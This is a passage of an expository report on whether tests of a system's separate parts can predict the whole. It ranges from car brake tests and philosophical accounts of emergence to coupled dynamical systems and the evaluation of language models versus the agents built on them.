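# Can tests of its parts predict what a complex system will do? Neurons and brains, language models and agents

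## What does it mean to predict a whole from tests of its parts?

Predicting a whole from its parts means testing a system's components separately and inferring from the results how the assembled system will behave. Engineers do this when they rate a bolt before the bridge is built. Physiologists do it when they record from a single nerve cell to draw conclusions about a brain, and AI developers do it when they question a language model to draw conclusions about the software that other people will build on it. The inference is sometimes reliable, but a system can still behave in ways nobody expected even when every part has passed its test.

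In this report, a component is a part of a system that someone can remove and test by itself. An isolated test is a test of a component outside the system, with inputs the tester chooses. The arrangement is which components connect to which, how strongly, and by what rule they affect each other. System behaviour is what the assembled system does in its surroundings, which is what we are trying to predict.

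*Definition of System*, from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. Philosophers would call such behaviour emergent, in a weaker or stronger sense. Under this definition, the properties of the whole come from the parts and their own properties, and also from the relations among the parts, the system and its environment, which tests of isolated parts omit.

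### Four kinds of evidence

How well a prediction does depends on what the predictor may look at, and a car is enough to show it.

Someone who can only test a car's parts separately can still predict the car's weight by weighing each part and adding up the results. The total is the same however the parts are assembled.

To predict how much of a car's weight rests on its front wheels, the predictor needs the weight of each part and also the parts' arrangement, which here means where each one sits. The load on the front wheels can then be calculated, even for a moving car. Braking shifts load from the rear wheels to the front. The shift equals the car's weight, times its deceleration as a fraction of gravity, times the height of its centre of gravity, divided by the distance between the axles. A car of 1,600 kg with its centre of gravity half a metre up and its axles 2.8 metres apart, braking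 at 0.8 of gravity, moves about 230 kg of load forward. No single part has this property, but the predictor can calculate it before the car is built.

The third kind of evidence is the test in place, which measures or manipulates a component while it works inside the system. Components "are affected by being in the system", as a teaching text from the Open University puts it. In a car, the temperatures and pressures that a brake meets depend on the rest of the car, whereas on a bench the tester picks them. The US rule on car brakes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, contains a test in place for certain cars without antilock brakes. Testers fit a torque-measuring wheel at each corner of the car and brake repeatedly from 50 and 100 km/h. From the torque of each brake, the weight on each axle and the geometry of the car, they calculate how much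 of the road's grip each axle uses, which indicates whether the rear wheels would lock before the front ones.

The same rule requires a test of the whole car for stopping distance. Testers load the car to its maximum weight, bring it to 100 km/h on a surface with a specified grip, and measure how far it travels after the driver presses the brake pedal. It must stop within 70 metres.

Brake tests from 2018 suggest why a calculation from the parts would be a poor substitute for testing the whole. According to *Tesla Model 3 brake test*, by the US product-testing magazine Consumer Reports, the Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. About a week later Tesla sent out new software for the antilock brakes, and the magazine's testers measured 133 feet. The software changed how the brakes respond to signals from the wheels, which is part of how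 the car's parts are arranged. It left the car's weight, brake discs and tyres unchanged. Tests of each mechanical part alone would therefore have given the same results before and after the update, and a prediction based on them would have missed the 19-foot difference.

The software can also be considered a part, since Tesla could test it on a bench. The line between component and arrangement is partly the tester's choice, so anyone who claims to predict a whole from its parts should say where they draw the line.

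Each step is stronger than the last because it closes a gap the last one left open. Knowing how the parts are arranged adds the connections between them. A test in place checks whether a component still behaves inside the system as it did outside. A test of the whole leaves nothing to infer, but only for the conditions tested. A car that stops in 133 feet on a dry track may need several times that distance on ice. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, from the American Software Testing Qualifications Board, describes a similar order for software, from single components, through their integration, to complete systems and their acceptance. When the levels are run in sequence, passing one is often part of the condition for starting the next. Good component results are then a reason to go on to test the system, but they don't replace that test.

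Whether the parts can predict the whole therefore depends on both the evidence we have and the property we want to predict. The weakest evidence is enough to predict a car's weight, but even a complete set of mechanical measurements is not enough to predict its braking distance.

### What counts as a prediction

To explain the improvement, a Tesla spokeswoman told Consumer Reports that the new software adapts better to variations in how drivers use the brakes and to different conditions, and Fortune (2018) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on a gain for "repeated heavy braking events". This explanation may well be right, but it came after the first measurement and gives no figure for the next car. It is also possible to predict without an explanation. A driver who has stopped the same car a thousand times can predict the next stop without knowing how a brake works.

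*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) observes that many disciplines use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model which explains well will also predict well. Shmueli argues that people often confuse the two aims, and that the difference between them affects every step of building a model. The same distinction applies when predicting a whole from its parts. Investigators can explain a system's failure by tracing it to one component, but a test of that component might not have predicted the failure.

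Predicting a single event also differs from predicting an average or a tendency. An insurer can forecast how many accidents a city will have next year without being able to name one driver who will have one. Under the brake rule, a car gets six stops and passes if at least one is within the 70-metre limit. If a car meets the limit on only three tries in ten, and the tries are independent, the chance that it misses on all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%, so it passes about 88% of the time. A pass is therefore decent evidence that the car can stop in 70 metres, but weak evidence of how often it does, and even weaker evidence of whether it will on the next stop.

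### A neuron and the brain it belongs to

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and is nearly the same size every time. The spike travels down a long fibre towards other cells. At the end of the fibre, the signal usually has to cross a synapse, a junction where the first neuron releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

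To test a neuron in isolation, an experimenter keeps it alive in a dish or a slice of tissue, blocks its synapses with drugs, injects known currents through an electrode, and counts the spikes. The experimenter then plots spikes per second against current. In a living animal, the current comes instead from other neurons, often thousands, some of which receive signals back from the cell.

Here too, we need to state what we are trying to predict. We might hope to use a neuron's curve to predict when the next spike will occur, the average number of spikes per second, or whether the animal turns left. Predicting the average correctly would not imply that we could predict the turn.

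### A model and the agent built around it

A large language model, or model for short, is a trained network that turns a text input into a text output or a request to use a tool. AI researchers already distinguish models from the systems that contain them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives content filters as another example of an added component.

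*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a model on its own "stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is included in the input. The scaffold is the software that builds these inputs, keeps the memory and carries out the model's actions. A tool is a function that the scaffold lets the model request, such as a calculator, a web search or a command that writes a file. The environment is whatever the model's actions can change, such as a folder of documents, a database or a website. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, acting over many steps in an environment.

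Many authors call the scaffold a harness. Some use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble beforehand, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the software that then runs the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. "Scaffold" can refer to both.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a safety test for agents in office settings, write the system under test as a triple,

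S = (M, H, E),

where M is the model, H the scaffold (H for harness) and E the environment. At turn t the environment is in some state s_t. The scaffold turns that state and the history so far into an observation o_t. The model receives the observation and returns text, perhaps with a request for an action a_t. The scaffold checks the request and carries it out if its rules permit, the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the next turn starts from there. Asked to correct a price list, for instance, an agent might list the folder, read the file and write a new version. Those three tools are all that the scaffold of Bisconti and colleagues offers. Without the last of them, the same model could not damage a file whatever text it produced.

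*When Agents Fail* (2026) defines an agent as a scaffold applied to a model, written H[M], and treats the environment as separate. This is mostly a choice of notation. A company could move the model and scaffold from one office to another, but the model, scaffold and environment together produce the behaviour, so a test score applies to all three together. A configuration is one particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and environment.

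For an agent, system behaviour means what happens in the environment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* illustrates this with the sentence "I have booked the flight", which a model can produce whether or not a booking exists.

The four kinds of evidence take the following forms for brains and for language model agents. How fair it is to compare one model with one neuron among billions is a separate question.

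| Evidence | Neuron and brain | Model and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts tested alone | Spikes from a cell in a dish, under a current that the experimenter sets | The model's answers to written questions, without tools |
| Parts tested alone plus their arrangement | The same recordings, plus a connectome with the strengths of the synapses | The same answers, plus the scaffold's code, its tools and a description of the environment |
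| Parts tested in place | Recordings from the cell in a living animal, or the effect of silencing it | Logs of the model's outputs inside a running agent, or the effect of swapping in another model |
| The whole tested | The animal's behaviour | Runs of the agent, with a check of the files and records it leaves behind |

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

What a test result means for an agent also depends on whether the test measures capability or propensity. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has the capability to do something if it would usually succeed when it tried, and that its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model that knows how to instruct someone in building a biological weapon but declines to do so has the capability without the propensity.

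The two also call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. For capability they take over a standard formula from the theory of human testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. More of a propensity can hurt. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model takes the first, a reckless one the third, and only a model between them picks the best. Each task therefore gets a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and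 the chance of success becomes a hill:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the propensity and A scales the top of the hill to 1. If u goes to infinity, the capability formula returns.

The team used prompts to push models from six families towards one tendency or its opposite. Propensities estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. Both sets of tasks tested the models in isolation, so the results show that a component's tendencies predict the same component's later answers, but not whether they predict the behaviour of an agent that contains it.

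The measuring scales are still rough. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They had a language model judge, for each of 8,374 test items, which range of a seven-step scale would lead to the right answer. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one step for 83.2%.

A measure of propensity also means little without a measure of capability. Bisconti and colleagues separate capability failures, in which an agent cannot operate in its environment (for example, it calls the wrong tool or writes an invalid file), from safety failures, in which it can and uses that ability to bring about a dangerous state. An agent that never manages to change a file will record no safety failures, whatever its propensity.

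For neurons, the question is how much of an animal's behaviour we could predict from the responses of single cells, and how much more we could predict if we also had the connectome. For language models, the question is how far a model's text answers reveal what an agent will be able to do, and what it will tend to do, once a scaffold turns text into action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the term "scaffold-generalization" for one form of this inference, which assumes that a model's answers to described situations show how agents built on it will act.

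## Which properties of a whole follow from those of its parts?

Tests of a car's separate parts can predict its weight but not its stopping distance. Philosophers and scientists have tried since the nineteenth century to explain the difference in general terms. They disagree in large part because they allow different evidence to be used in the prediction.

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

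In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of the *System of Logic* (1843), Mill says that we can work out the joint effect of two causes from their separate effects when the law that describes each cause acting alone also describes its share of the joint effect. Forces, for example, meet this condition. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill named this principle the composition of causes, after the composition of forces in mechanics.

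Causes can add up even when they cancel each other out. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, the level may stay the same even though each has its full effect. In a footnote, Mill notes that water drains more slowly as the pressure falls, and rightly says that this doesn't affect the principle. But it matters for testing, because a flow rate measured when the reservoir is full will be wrong when it is half empty. Isolated tests can predict the level only if they cover the depths that will occur in use.

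Mill thought chemistry worked differently. Hydrogen and oxygen make water, which resembles neither, and the taste of sugar of lead (lead acetate) is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. In such cases, the laws that the substances obeyed separately stop applying, and new ones, which Mill calls heteropathic, replace them. Chemists therefore had to test each new combination by experiment. But the water still weighs as much as the hydrogen and oxygen that went into it. Mill's distinction is therefore between kinds of properties rather than kinds of objects, and one substance can have both kinds of properties.

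Mill did not expect chemistry to stay this way forever. A new law that appears in a fairly simple combination may then combine with other laws additively. Facts about life might therefore follow from "comparatively simple laws of life", even if they never follow from the laws of the chemical elements. By the same reasoning, testers who cannot predict a system's behaviour from its smallest parts may be able to predict it from medium-sized assemblies of those parts.

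### What Broad lets the predictor know

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, uses two taps to show that addition can fail even without chemistry. If one tap delivers 10 litres a minute when it runs alone and the other delivers 8, together they may not deliver 18. If both draw on one pipe, each may slow down when the other opens. If one runs hot and the other cold, each delivers its usual amount, but the water changes volume as it mixes. Testing each tap alone would miss both effects. Putting a flow meter on each tap while both run, which is a test in place, would detect the effect of the shared pipe, but detecting the change of volume requires measuring the water in the tank.

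Broad concludes that to predict any whole, we need to know how its parts behave separately and the law by which those behaviours combine, and that this law never follows from the separate behaviours. When we seem to manage without it, we are relying on "a suppressed premise" that a law of composition we found by measuring other wholes also holds for the new one. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run from a description of its construction, because the laws of mechanics have held for many other assemblies of springs and wheels.

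Broad uses "arrangement" to mean only the proportions and positions of the parts. If the word also covers the rule by which the parts affect each other, then the arrangement already includes the law of composition. Broad's point is then that somebody had to learn that rule from wholes.

Broad calls the behaviour of a whole emergent if the predictor could not deduce it from a certain body of knowledge. Each clause of his definition specifies what that knowledge includes.

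- The deduction must fail "even in theory". Lack of time, computing power or good instruments does not count. Broad imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Behaviour is emergent only if the archangel would fail as well.
- The predictor has "the most complete knowledge of the behaviour of its components", which means the results of every possible test and not just of those that someone has run.
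- The predictor may study the components "taken separately or in other combinations". This is generous. To predict silver chloride, a chemist may examine silver in every other compound, and chlorine likewise. Only silver chloride itself is off limits.
- The predictor also knows "their proportions and arrangements in this whole", and so has the full blueprint.

Behaviour that is emergent in this sense can still be perfectly regular. Broad writes a whole as R(A, B, C), meaning components A, B and C in relation R, and assumes that all wholes of that form behave alike. A chemist who has studied one sample of silver chloride can therefore predict how the next will behave, although nobody could have predicted the behaviour of the first.

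Philosophers now call this strong emergence. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent property, even in principle, from the parts and their arrangement. Mill's heteropathic effects differ slightly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains. Mill described causes that produce an effect, whereas Broad described how a whole's features depend on underlying conditions that do not cause them.

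### What quantum mechanics changed

Broad's most plausible example was chemistry, but within two years it began to look doubtful. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the chemical bond, and chemists now routinely calculate the properties of molecules. Reductionists reply to Broad that chemical behaviour looked impossible to deduce only because nobody yet had the right law of composition. They argue that someone with unlimited ability to calculate could use quantum mechanics to deduce the properties of silver chloride without a sample.

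This seems right as an answer to the example. Broad had allowed for the possibility, describing chemistry only "so far as we know at present" and admitting that no conclusive case of emergence was available. It is less clear whether the new physics also ended British emergentism as a movement. Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that the movement fell because it conflicted with quantum mechanics, not because philosophers criticized it. Hilbert and Sartenaer present evidence against that account in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025).

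The reply does not affect the suppressed premise. Physicists relied heavily on the light that atoms emit and absorb to develop quantum mechanics, and an atom is already a whole. They did not get the theory by studying particles one at a time, and they then checked it on larger wholes. They gained a single law of composition for an enormous number of compounds, whereas Broad had feared that each compound might need its own.

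The predictor also has to supply the arrangement of the parts. Broad mentions acetone and propionaldehyde, which contain the same ten atoms joined in different ways. A quantum calculation starts from the Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy of the particles. According to Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, compounds with the same formula but different structures have identical Hamiltonians, so chemists cannot strictly derive the structure from the theory. In practice, they specify the positions of the nuclei. Philosophers of chemistry still disagree about whether solving the measurement problem, the puzzle of how definite outcomes arise in quantum mechanics, would make this derivation possible.

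Quantum mechanics doesn't affect another of Broad's examples, the smell of ammonia. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce that ammonia dissolves in water and changes the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but still could not deduce what it smells like. This argument is about conscious experience. It gives no reason to think the archangel couldn't deduce how someone would react to the smell, for example by pulling away, and behaviour is what a physiologist or an engineer usually wants to predict.

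The calculation can also be too large to do exactly. An exact quantum description of n particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they check against measured compounds. Broad remarked that chemists and physiologists must in practice behave as if the things they study had emergent properties, and this is still good advice for many large molecules.

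### Properties that ignore arrangement

No predictor has unlimited powers of calculation, so it helps to know which properties of a whole are easy to predict from its parts. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) gives four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate of the parts' properties. The mass of a pile of stones meets all four, but its stability does not, because it depends on how the stones are arranged.

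| Condition | Mass of the pile | Stability of the pile |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged | Met: the stones weigh the same in any order | Not met, unless the stones are exactly alike: a round stone may sit safely on top but bring the pile down from the bottom |
| Adding or removing a part changes at most the amount of the property | Met: the pile loses the mass of the stone that we take away | Not met: without one low stone, the pile may collapse |
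| Splitting the system into groups and recombining them leaves the property unchanged | Met: we can weigh the stones in batches and add up the results | Not met: two piles that stand on the ground may fall if we put one on top of the other |
| The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property | Met: no stone makes another heavier | Not met: stones hold each other up and push each other aside |

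Even the mass of a whole is only very nearly the sum of the masses of its parts. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately, because they release energy when they bind. For stones and cars, the difference is far too small to matter.

An aggregate property can be a product as well as a sum. In an idealised chain of amplifiers, for example, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones, whatever their order. Wimsatt points out that order does matter for real amplifiers, because they have limits. Suppose that amplifier A doubles its input but cannot put out more than 4 volts, while B multiplies its input by ten and can reach 100 volts. Tested alone with an input of 1 volt, they put out 2 and 10 volts, which suggests that the pair will put out 20. It does if A comes first, but if B comes first, A receives 10 volts and puts out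 only 4. The separate tests were accurate, but they did not include the 10-volt input that A receives from B.

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails one or more of the conditions. This is a much weaker claim than Broad's, as an electronic oscillator shows. We can make one by joining a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source, although none of these parts oscillates alone. If the resistance is small, the frequency is close to

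f = 1/(2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance. With 1 millihenry and 1 microfarad, it comes to about 5,000 cycles a second. Isolated tests of the parts plus a circuit diagram are enough to predict it. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, observes that most scientists call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, whereas most philosophical accounts of emergence exclude reduction. A physicist and a philosopher can therefore argue over whether the oscillator is emergent while agreeing on every fact about it.

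The circuit is an easy case because its parts keep their properties when connected. The biologist Richard Levins, whose classification Wimsatt adopts, called such systems "composed" and said that we can specify their parts completely by studying each one in isolation. In systems he called "evolved", the subsystems have evolved together, and it may be hard even to say what the relevant parts are. A brain is an evolved system, so a prediction that would be routine for a circuit needs justification for a brain.

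### Parts that interact weakly

Many systems fall between a heap of separate parts and a whole that can't be taken apart. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form subsystems and interact much more strongly within each subsystem than between subsystems.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If all cubicles hold the same amount of heat per degree, the temperature Tᵢ of cubicle i changes at the rate

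dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large within a room, small through a wall between rooms, and zero where two cubicles do not touch.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and each cubicle backs onto one in the other room. Let r be 1 per hour within a room and 0.01 per hour through the wall. One room's cubicles start at 10 and 20 degrees, and the other's at 25 and 35. After three hours, the cubicles within each room differ by only about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms' averages still differ by 14 degrees. After a week, the averages differ by about half a degree.

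Suppose someone tests the cooler room alone, with perfect insulation all round. The test predicts that the room will settle at 15 degrees. In the real case, this prediction is off by less than half a degree after three hours but by about 7 degrees after a week. Simon's general result is that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short times, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" over long times. To forecast the warmer room's average temperature next week, we need to know the cooler room's average, but not whether its cubicles began at 10 and 20 degrees or both at 15.

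The result of a successful test on an isolated part therefore holds in the whole system only for a limited time, which is longer the weaker the part's outside connections are. Simon thinks that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. In most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly also lie close together, which makes the groups easy to find. But Simon says that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and specific interactions over great distances. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to where one subsystem of a brain ends and another begins.

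### Knowing the laws without being able to derive the whole

Simon accepted that the laws governing the parts determine the whole, but argued that inferring the whole from them can be hard enough to make a reductionist a "pragmatic holist". In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) similarly accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that scientists can therefore reconstruct everything else from those laws.

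Anderson's argument is based on symmetry. In an ammonia molecule, a nitrogen atom sits at the tip of a pyramid with three hydrogen atoms at its base. The laws of physics are the same for this pyramid and its mirror image, and the molecule turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do. Living things make sugar molecules that all twist the same way, whereas chemists who synthesise them near thermal equilibrium get equal numbers of both kinds. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the sugar molecule keeps a shape that is less symmetrical than the laws. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson argues that it becomes sharp only in very large systems. To know which way the sugar in a beet twists, we need its history as well as a list of its atoms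 and the laws they obey.

Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, is Anderson's most striking case. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before they did. They eventually found the derivation, so it was possible, and better methods or faster computers might shorten the next delay. But experimenters had already seen superconductivity in 1911. To predict it, physicists would have had to find the same derivation without knowing that there was anything to look for.

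Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts, their starting state and the rules they follow, but only by simulating the system step by step. A tester with enough computing power can therefore predict a weakly emergent property from the parts and their arrangement, whereas predicting a strongly emergent one requires first seeing a sample of the whole.

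Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. In the best known, the Game of Life, a live cell survives each step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule is easy to check for one cell. Yet one starting pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stationary shapes, blinking shapes and a few that glide away for ever. People learned this by running the pattern. By contrast, the solution to the heat equation for Simon's building gives the temperatures on day seven without anyone working through days one to six.

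*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that weak emergence describes the limits of what we know and is not a feature of the world. A shortcut may exist that nobody has found. This objection is much weaker for systems where mathematicians have proved that there is no general shortcut, but for most natural systems nobody knows whether there is one. Either way, the forecaster has to run the simulation, and outside games like this one the rules are not exact. A simulation of a real system also starts from measurements of its parts, and small errors in those measurements may grow with every step.

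## How can parts that pass every test alone form a system that fails?

In Simon's building, heat always flows from a warmer cubicle to a cooler one, so connecting two cubicles brings their temperatures closer together. Other connections let parts push each other further from rest, so the whole system may be unstable even though each part passes its own test.

### Two parts that push each other

Let x measure how far a part is from rest. Left alone, the part follows

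dx/dt = −x,

so in each unit of time its distance from rest falls to about 37% of what it was. A second part, y, behaves in the same way. A tester can disturb either one by any amount and watch it settle. Now connect them so that each pushes the other with strength c:

dx/dt = −x + cy
dy/dt = −y + cx.

Adding the two equations gives an equation for the sum u = x + y, and subtracting them gives one for the difference v = x − y:

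du/dt = (−1 + c)u
dv/dt = (−1 − c)v.

Every state of the pair is a mixture of u and v, so the two growth rates, −1 + c and −1 − c, determine whether a disturbance grows or dies out. At c = 0.5 the rates are −0.5 and −1.5, and any disturbance dies out. At c = 2 they are +1 and −3, so the difference between the parts still shrinks toward zero, but their sum grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. If both parts start 0.01 from rest, each is about 220 from rest after ten units. A microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker produces a loud feedback tone for the same reason, even if both work perfectly when tested separately.

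No isolated test can reveal c. Removing y also removes the term cy, so the parts give the same results whether the pair would be stable or run away. More isolated tests or better instruments would not help. But knowing c is enough to predict stability, because the pair is stable if c is below 1 and runs away if c is above 1.

Testing the parts in place would also give a warning. After a nudge that pushes both parts in the same direction, a running pair takes twice as long to recover as a part alone when c = 0.5, and ten times as long when c = 0.9.

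The direction of the pushes matters as much as their strength. Suppose x still pushes y up, but y now pushes x down, so that the first equation becomes dx/dt = −x − cy. The terms with c then cancel when we work out how the squared distance from rest changes:

d(x² + y²)/dt = −2(x² + y²).

This pair oscillates at first, but it settles at c = 2 and would also settle at c = 200.

### Many parts

Ecologists long assumed that communities with more species and more links between them are more stable. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May challenged this with a criterion for large systems, which Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, restates. A system of many parts is almost certainly stable if

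d > σ√(nC),

and almost certainly unstable if d is smaller than the right-hand side. Here n is the number of parts, which for May were species. C is the connectance, the probability that one part directly affects another. The strengths of the connections average zero, some being positive and some negative, and σ is their spread (the standard deviation). The self-damping d is the rate at which each part returns to rest alone. May assigned the strengths at random, as the textbook *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, and did not take them from any real food web.

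Suppose the spread of strengths is 0.3, one tenth of the possible connections exist, and self-damping is 1. With 50 parts, the right-hand side is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, which is below the self-damping of 1, so the system is stable. With 250 parts, it is 0.3 × √25, or 1.5, which is above 1, so the system is unstable. The system becomes unstable at about 111 parts.

The square root arises because random pushes partly cancel. Each of the 250 parts receives about 25 pushes with a typical size of 0.3. Because their signs are mixed, their typical total is 1.5, compared with 7.5 if they all pointed the same way. A total of 1.5 is still more than a self-damping of 1 can offset.

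Isolated tests give the same result, d = 1, for every part in both systems. Beyond that result, the predictor needs only the number of parts and two statistics about their connections, not the strength of any particular connection. The criterion predicts only whether the state of rest is stable, so an ecologist cannot use it to predict which species will die out.

Critics objected for decades that real ecosystems are not random. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, analyzed systems in which every connected pair is a predator and its prey, so one gains from the other's presence and the other loses. With self-damping of 1, such a system is stable as long as σ√(nC) is below π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. For a spread of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, the limit rises from 40 species to 304. In the example above, it rises from about 111 parts to about 840, which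 makes the system of 250 stable.

Allesina and Tang found that connections in which both sides gain, or both lose, are destabilising. If we keep the example's connection strengths the same size but make every sign positive, the average push is about 0.24 (assuming that the strengths follow a bell curve). No pushes cancel out, so n × 0.1 × 0.24 has to stay below 1, and the limit drops to about 42 parts. The same components, with equally dense connections and pushes of the same sizes, can therefore become unstable at 42, 111 or 840 parts, depending only on the signs.

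Allesina and Tang also proved that, counterintuitively, giving a predator-prey network a realistic food-web structure makes it less likely to be stable.

These results describe typical systems, but Thorne shows how to check a particular one whose connections are known. The two connections between each pair of parts can be split into their average and a remainder that is equal and opposite in the two directions. The remainder cancels out of the rate at which the squared distance from rest shrinks, just as c did for the pair with opposite pushes. If the averages together are too weak to overcome the smallest self-damping in the system, the system is stable. A system that fails this check may still be stable, but a more general version, in which a computer searches for the best way to weight the parts, gives a definite answer. So near a state of rest, isolated tests and a complete description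 of the connections are enough to predict stability, even for a large system.

### Cells that are inert alone and active together

Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, showed that connecting two identical cells by diffusion can make their chemical concentrations diverge. Diffusion seems like the safest way to connect them because it normally evens out differences in concentration, just as heat flow evens out temperatures. Turing wanted to explain how an almost uniform embryo develops a pattern.

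Each of Turing's cells contains two substances, with concentrations X and Y. Reactions produce the first at a rate of 5X − 6Y + 1 and the second at 6X − 7Y + 1, so X speeds up the production of both and Y slows it down. The cell is at rest when both concentrations are 1. A single cell returns to that state after a disturbance. *Emergence of Function* (Rajapakse and Smale, 2016) gives the disturbance's growth rates as −1 and −1.

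Now put a membrane between two such cells that lets X through at 0.5 times the difference in concentration and Y at 4.5 times the difference. Turing starts the first cell slightly above rest and the second equally far below it. In the first cell, the following happens:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Starting excess over rest | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rate of production by the reactions | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Rate of loss through the membrane | 0.06 | 0.18 |
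| Net rate of increase | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The excesses of X and Y in the first cell each grow at twice their own size per unit of time, while the second cell falls below rest at the same pace. Y slows both reactions, and it leaks between the cells nine times as readily as X. Most of the extra Y that would have stopped the rise in the first cell escapes into the second, where it reduces production further. According to Rajapakse and Smale, the growth rates of the joined cells are 2, −1, −1 and −14, and one positive rate makes the pair unstable.

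Nijholt, Pereira and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chaotic behavior in diffusively coupled systems* that weak diffusion cannot destabilize stable parts and that very strong diffusion usually holds them together, so instability is mainly a risk at intermediate strengths. If we multiply both leakage rates in Turing's example by the same factor, the pair is stable when the factor is below about 0.026 or above about 4.2, and unstable in between.

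In Turing's equations, the drift continues until the equations no longer apply, for instance because a substance runs out. Smale (1976), in *A Mathematical Model of Two Cells Via Turing's Equation*, found reactions that keep the drift within bounds. The concentrations in each cell alone settle to constant values, but when the cells exchange substances through a membrane, the concentrations rise and fall forever. *Coupling functions* (2017) describes a pair of this kind that starts to oscillate when the coupling strength passes 0.6512.

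Smale called the isolated cells "mathematically dead". *Diffusive coupling of two well-mixed compartments elucidates elementary principles of protein-based pattern formation* (2020) quotes the phrase and reports the same property in the Min system, a set of proteins that oscillate inside living bacteria. A tester who examined Smale's cells one at a time would have rejected them for a pacemaker and accepted them for a steady chemical reactor. Both decisions would have been wrong for the coupled pair, because it oscillates.

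A stricter test of the isolated cell can rule out this particular failure. When Turing's cell is alone and starts with the excesses in the table, its excess of X rises from 0.06 to about 0.11 before dying away. A tester who records only where the cell ends up will miss the rise. Rajapakse and Smale prove that if identical cells move closer to rest at every moment and from every starting state, diffusion between them cannot make the tissue unstable.

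So tests of one cell can guarantee the behaviour of the whole if we know that the cells affect each other only by diffusion. Without that knowledge there is no guarantee, because the part with dx/dt = −x also passes the strict test, yet two of them together grow without limit at c = 2.

### When both the parts and their arrangement are known

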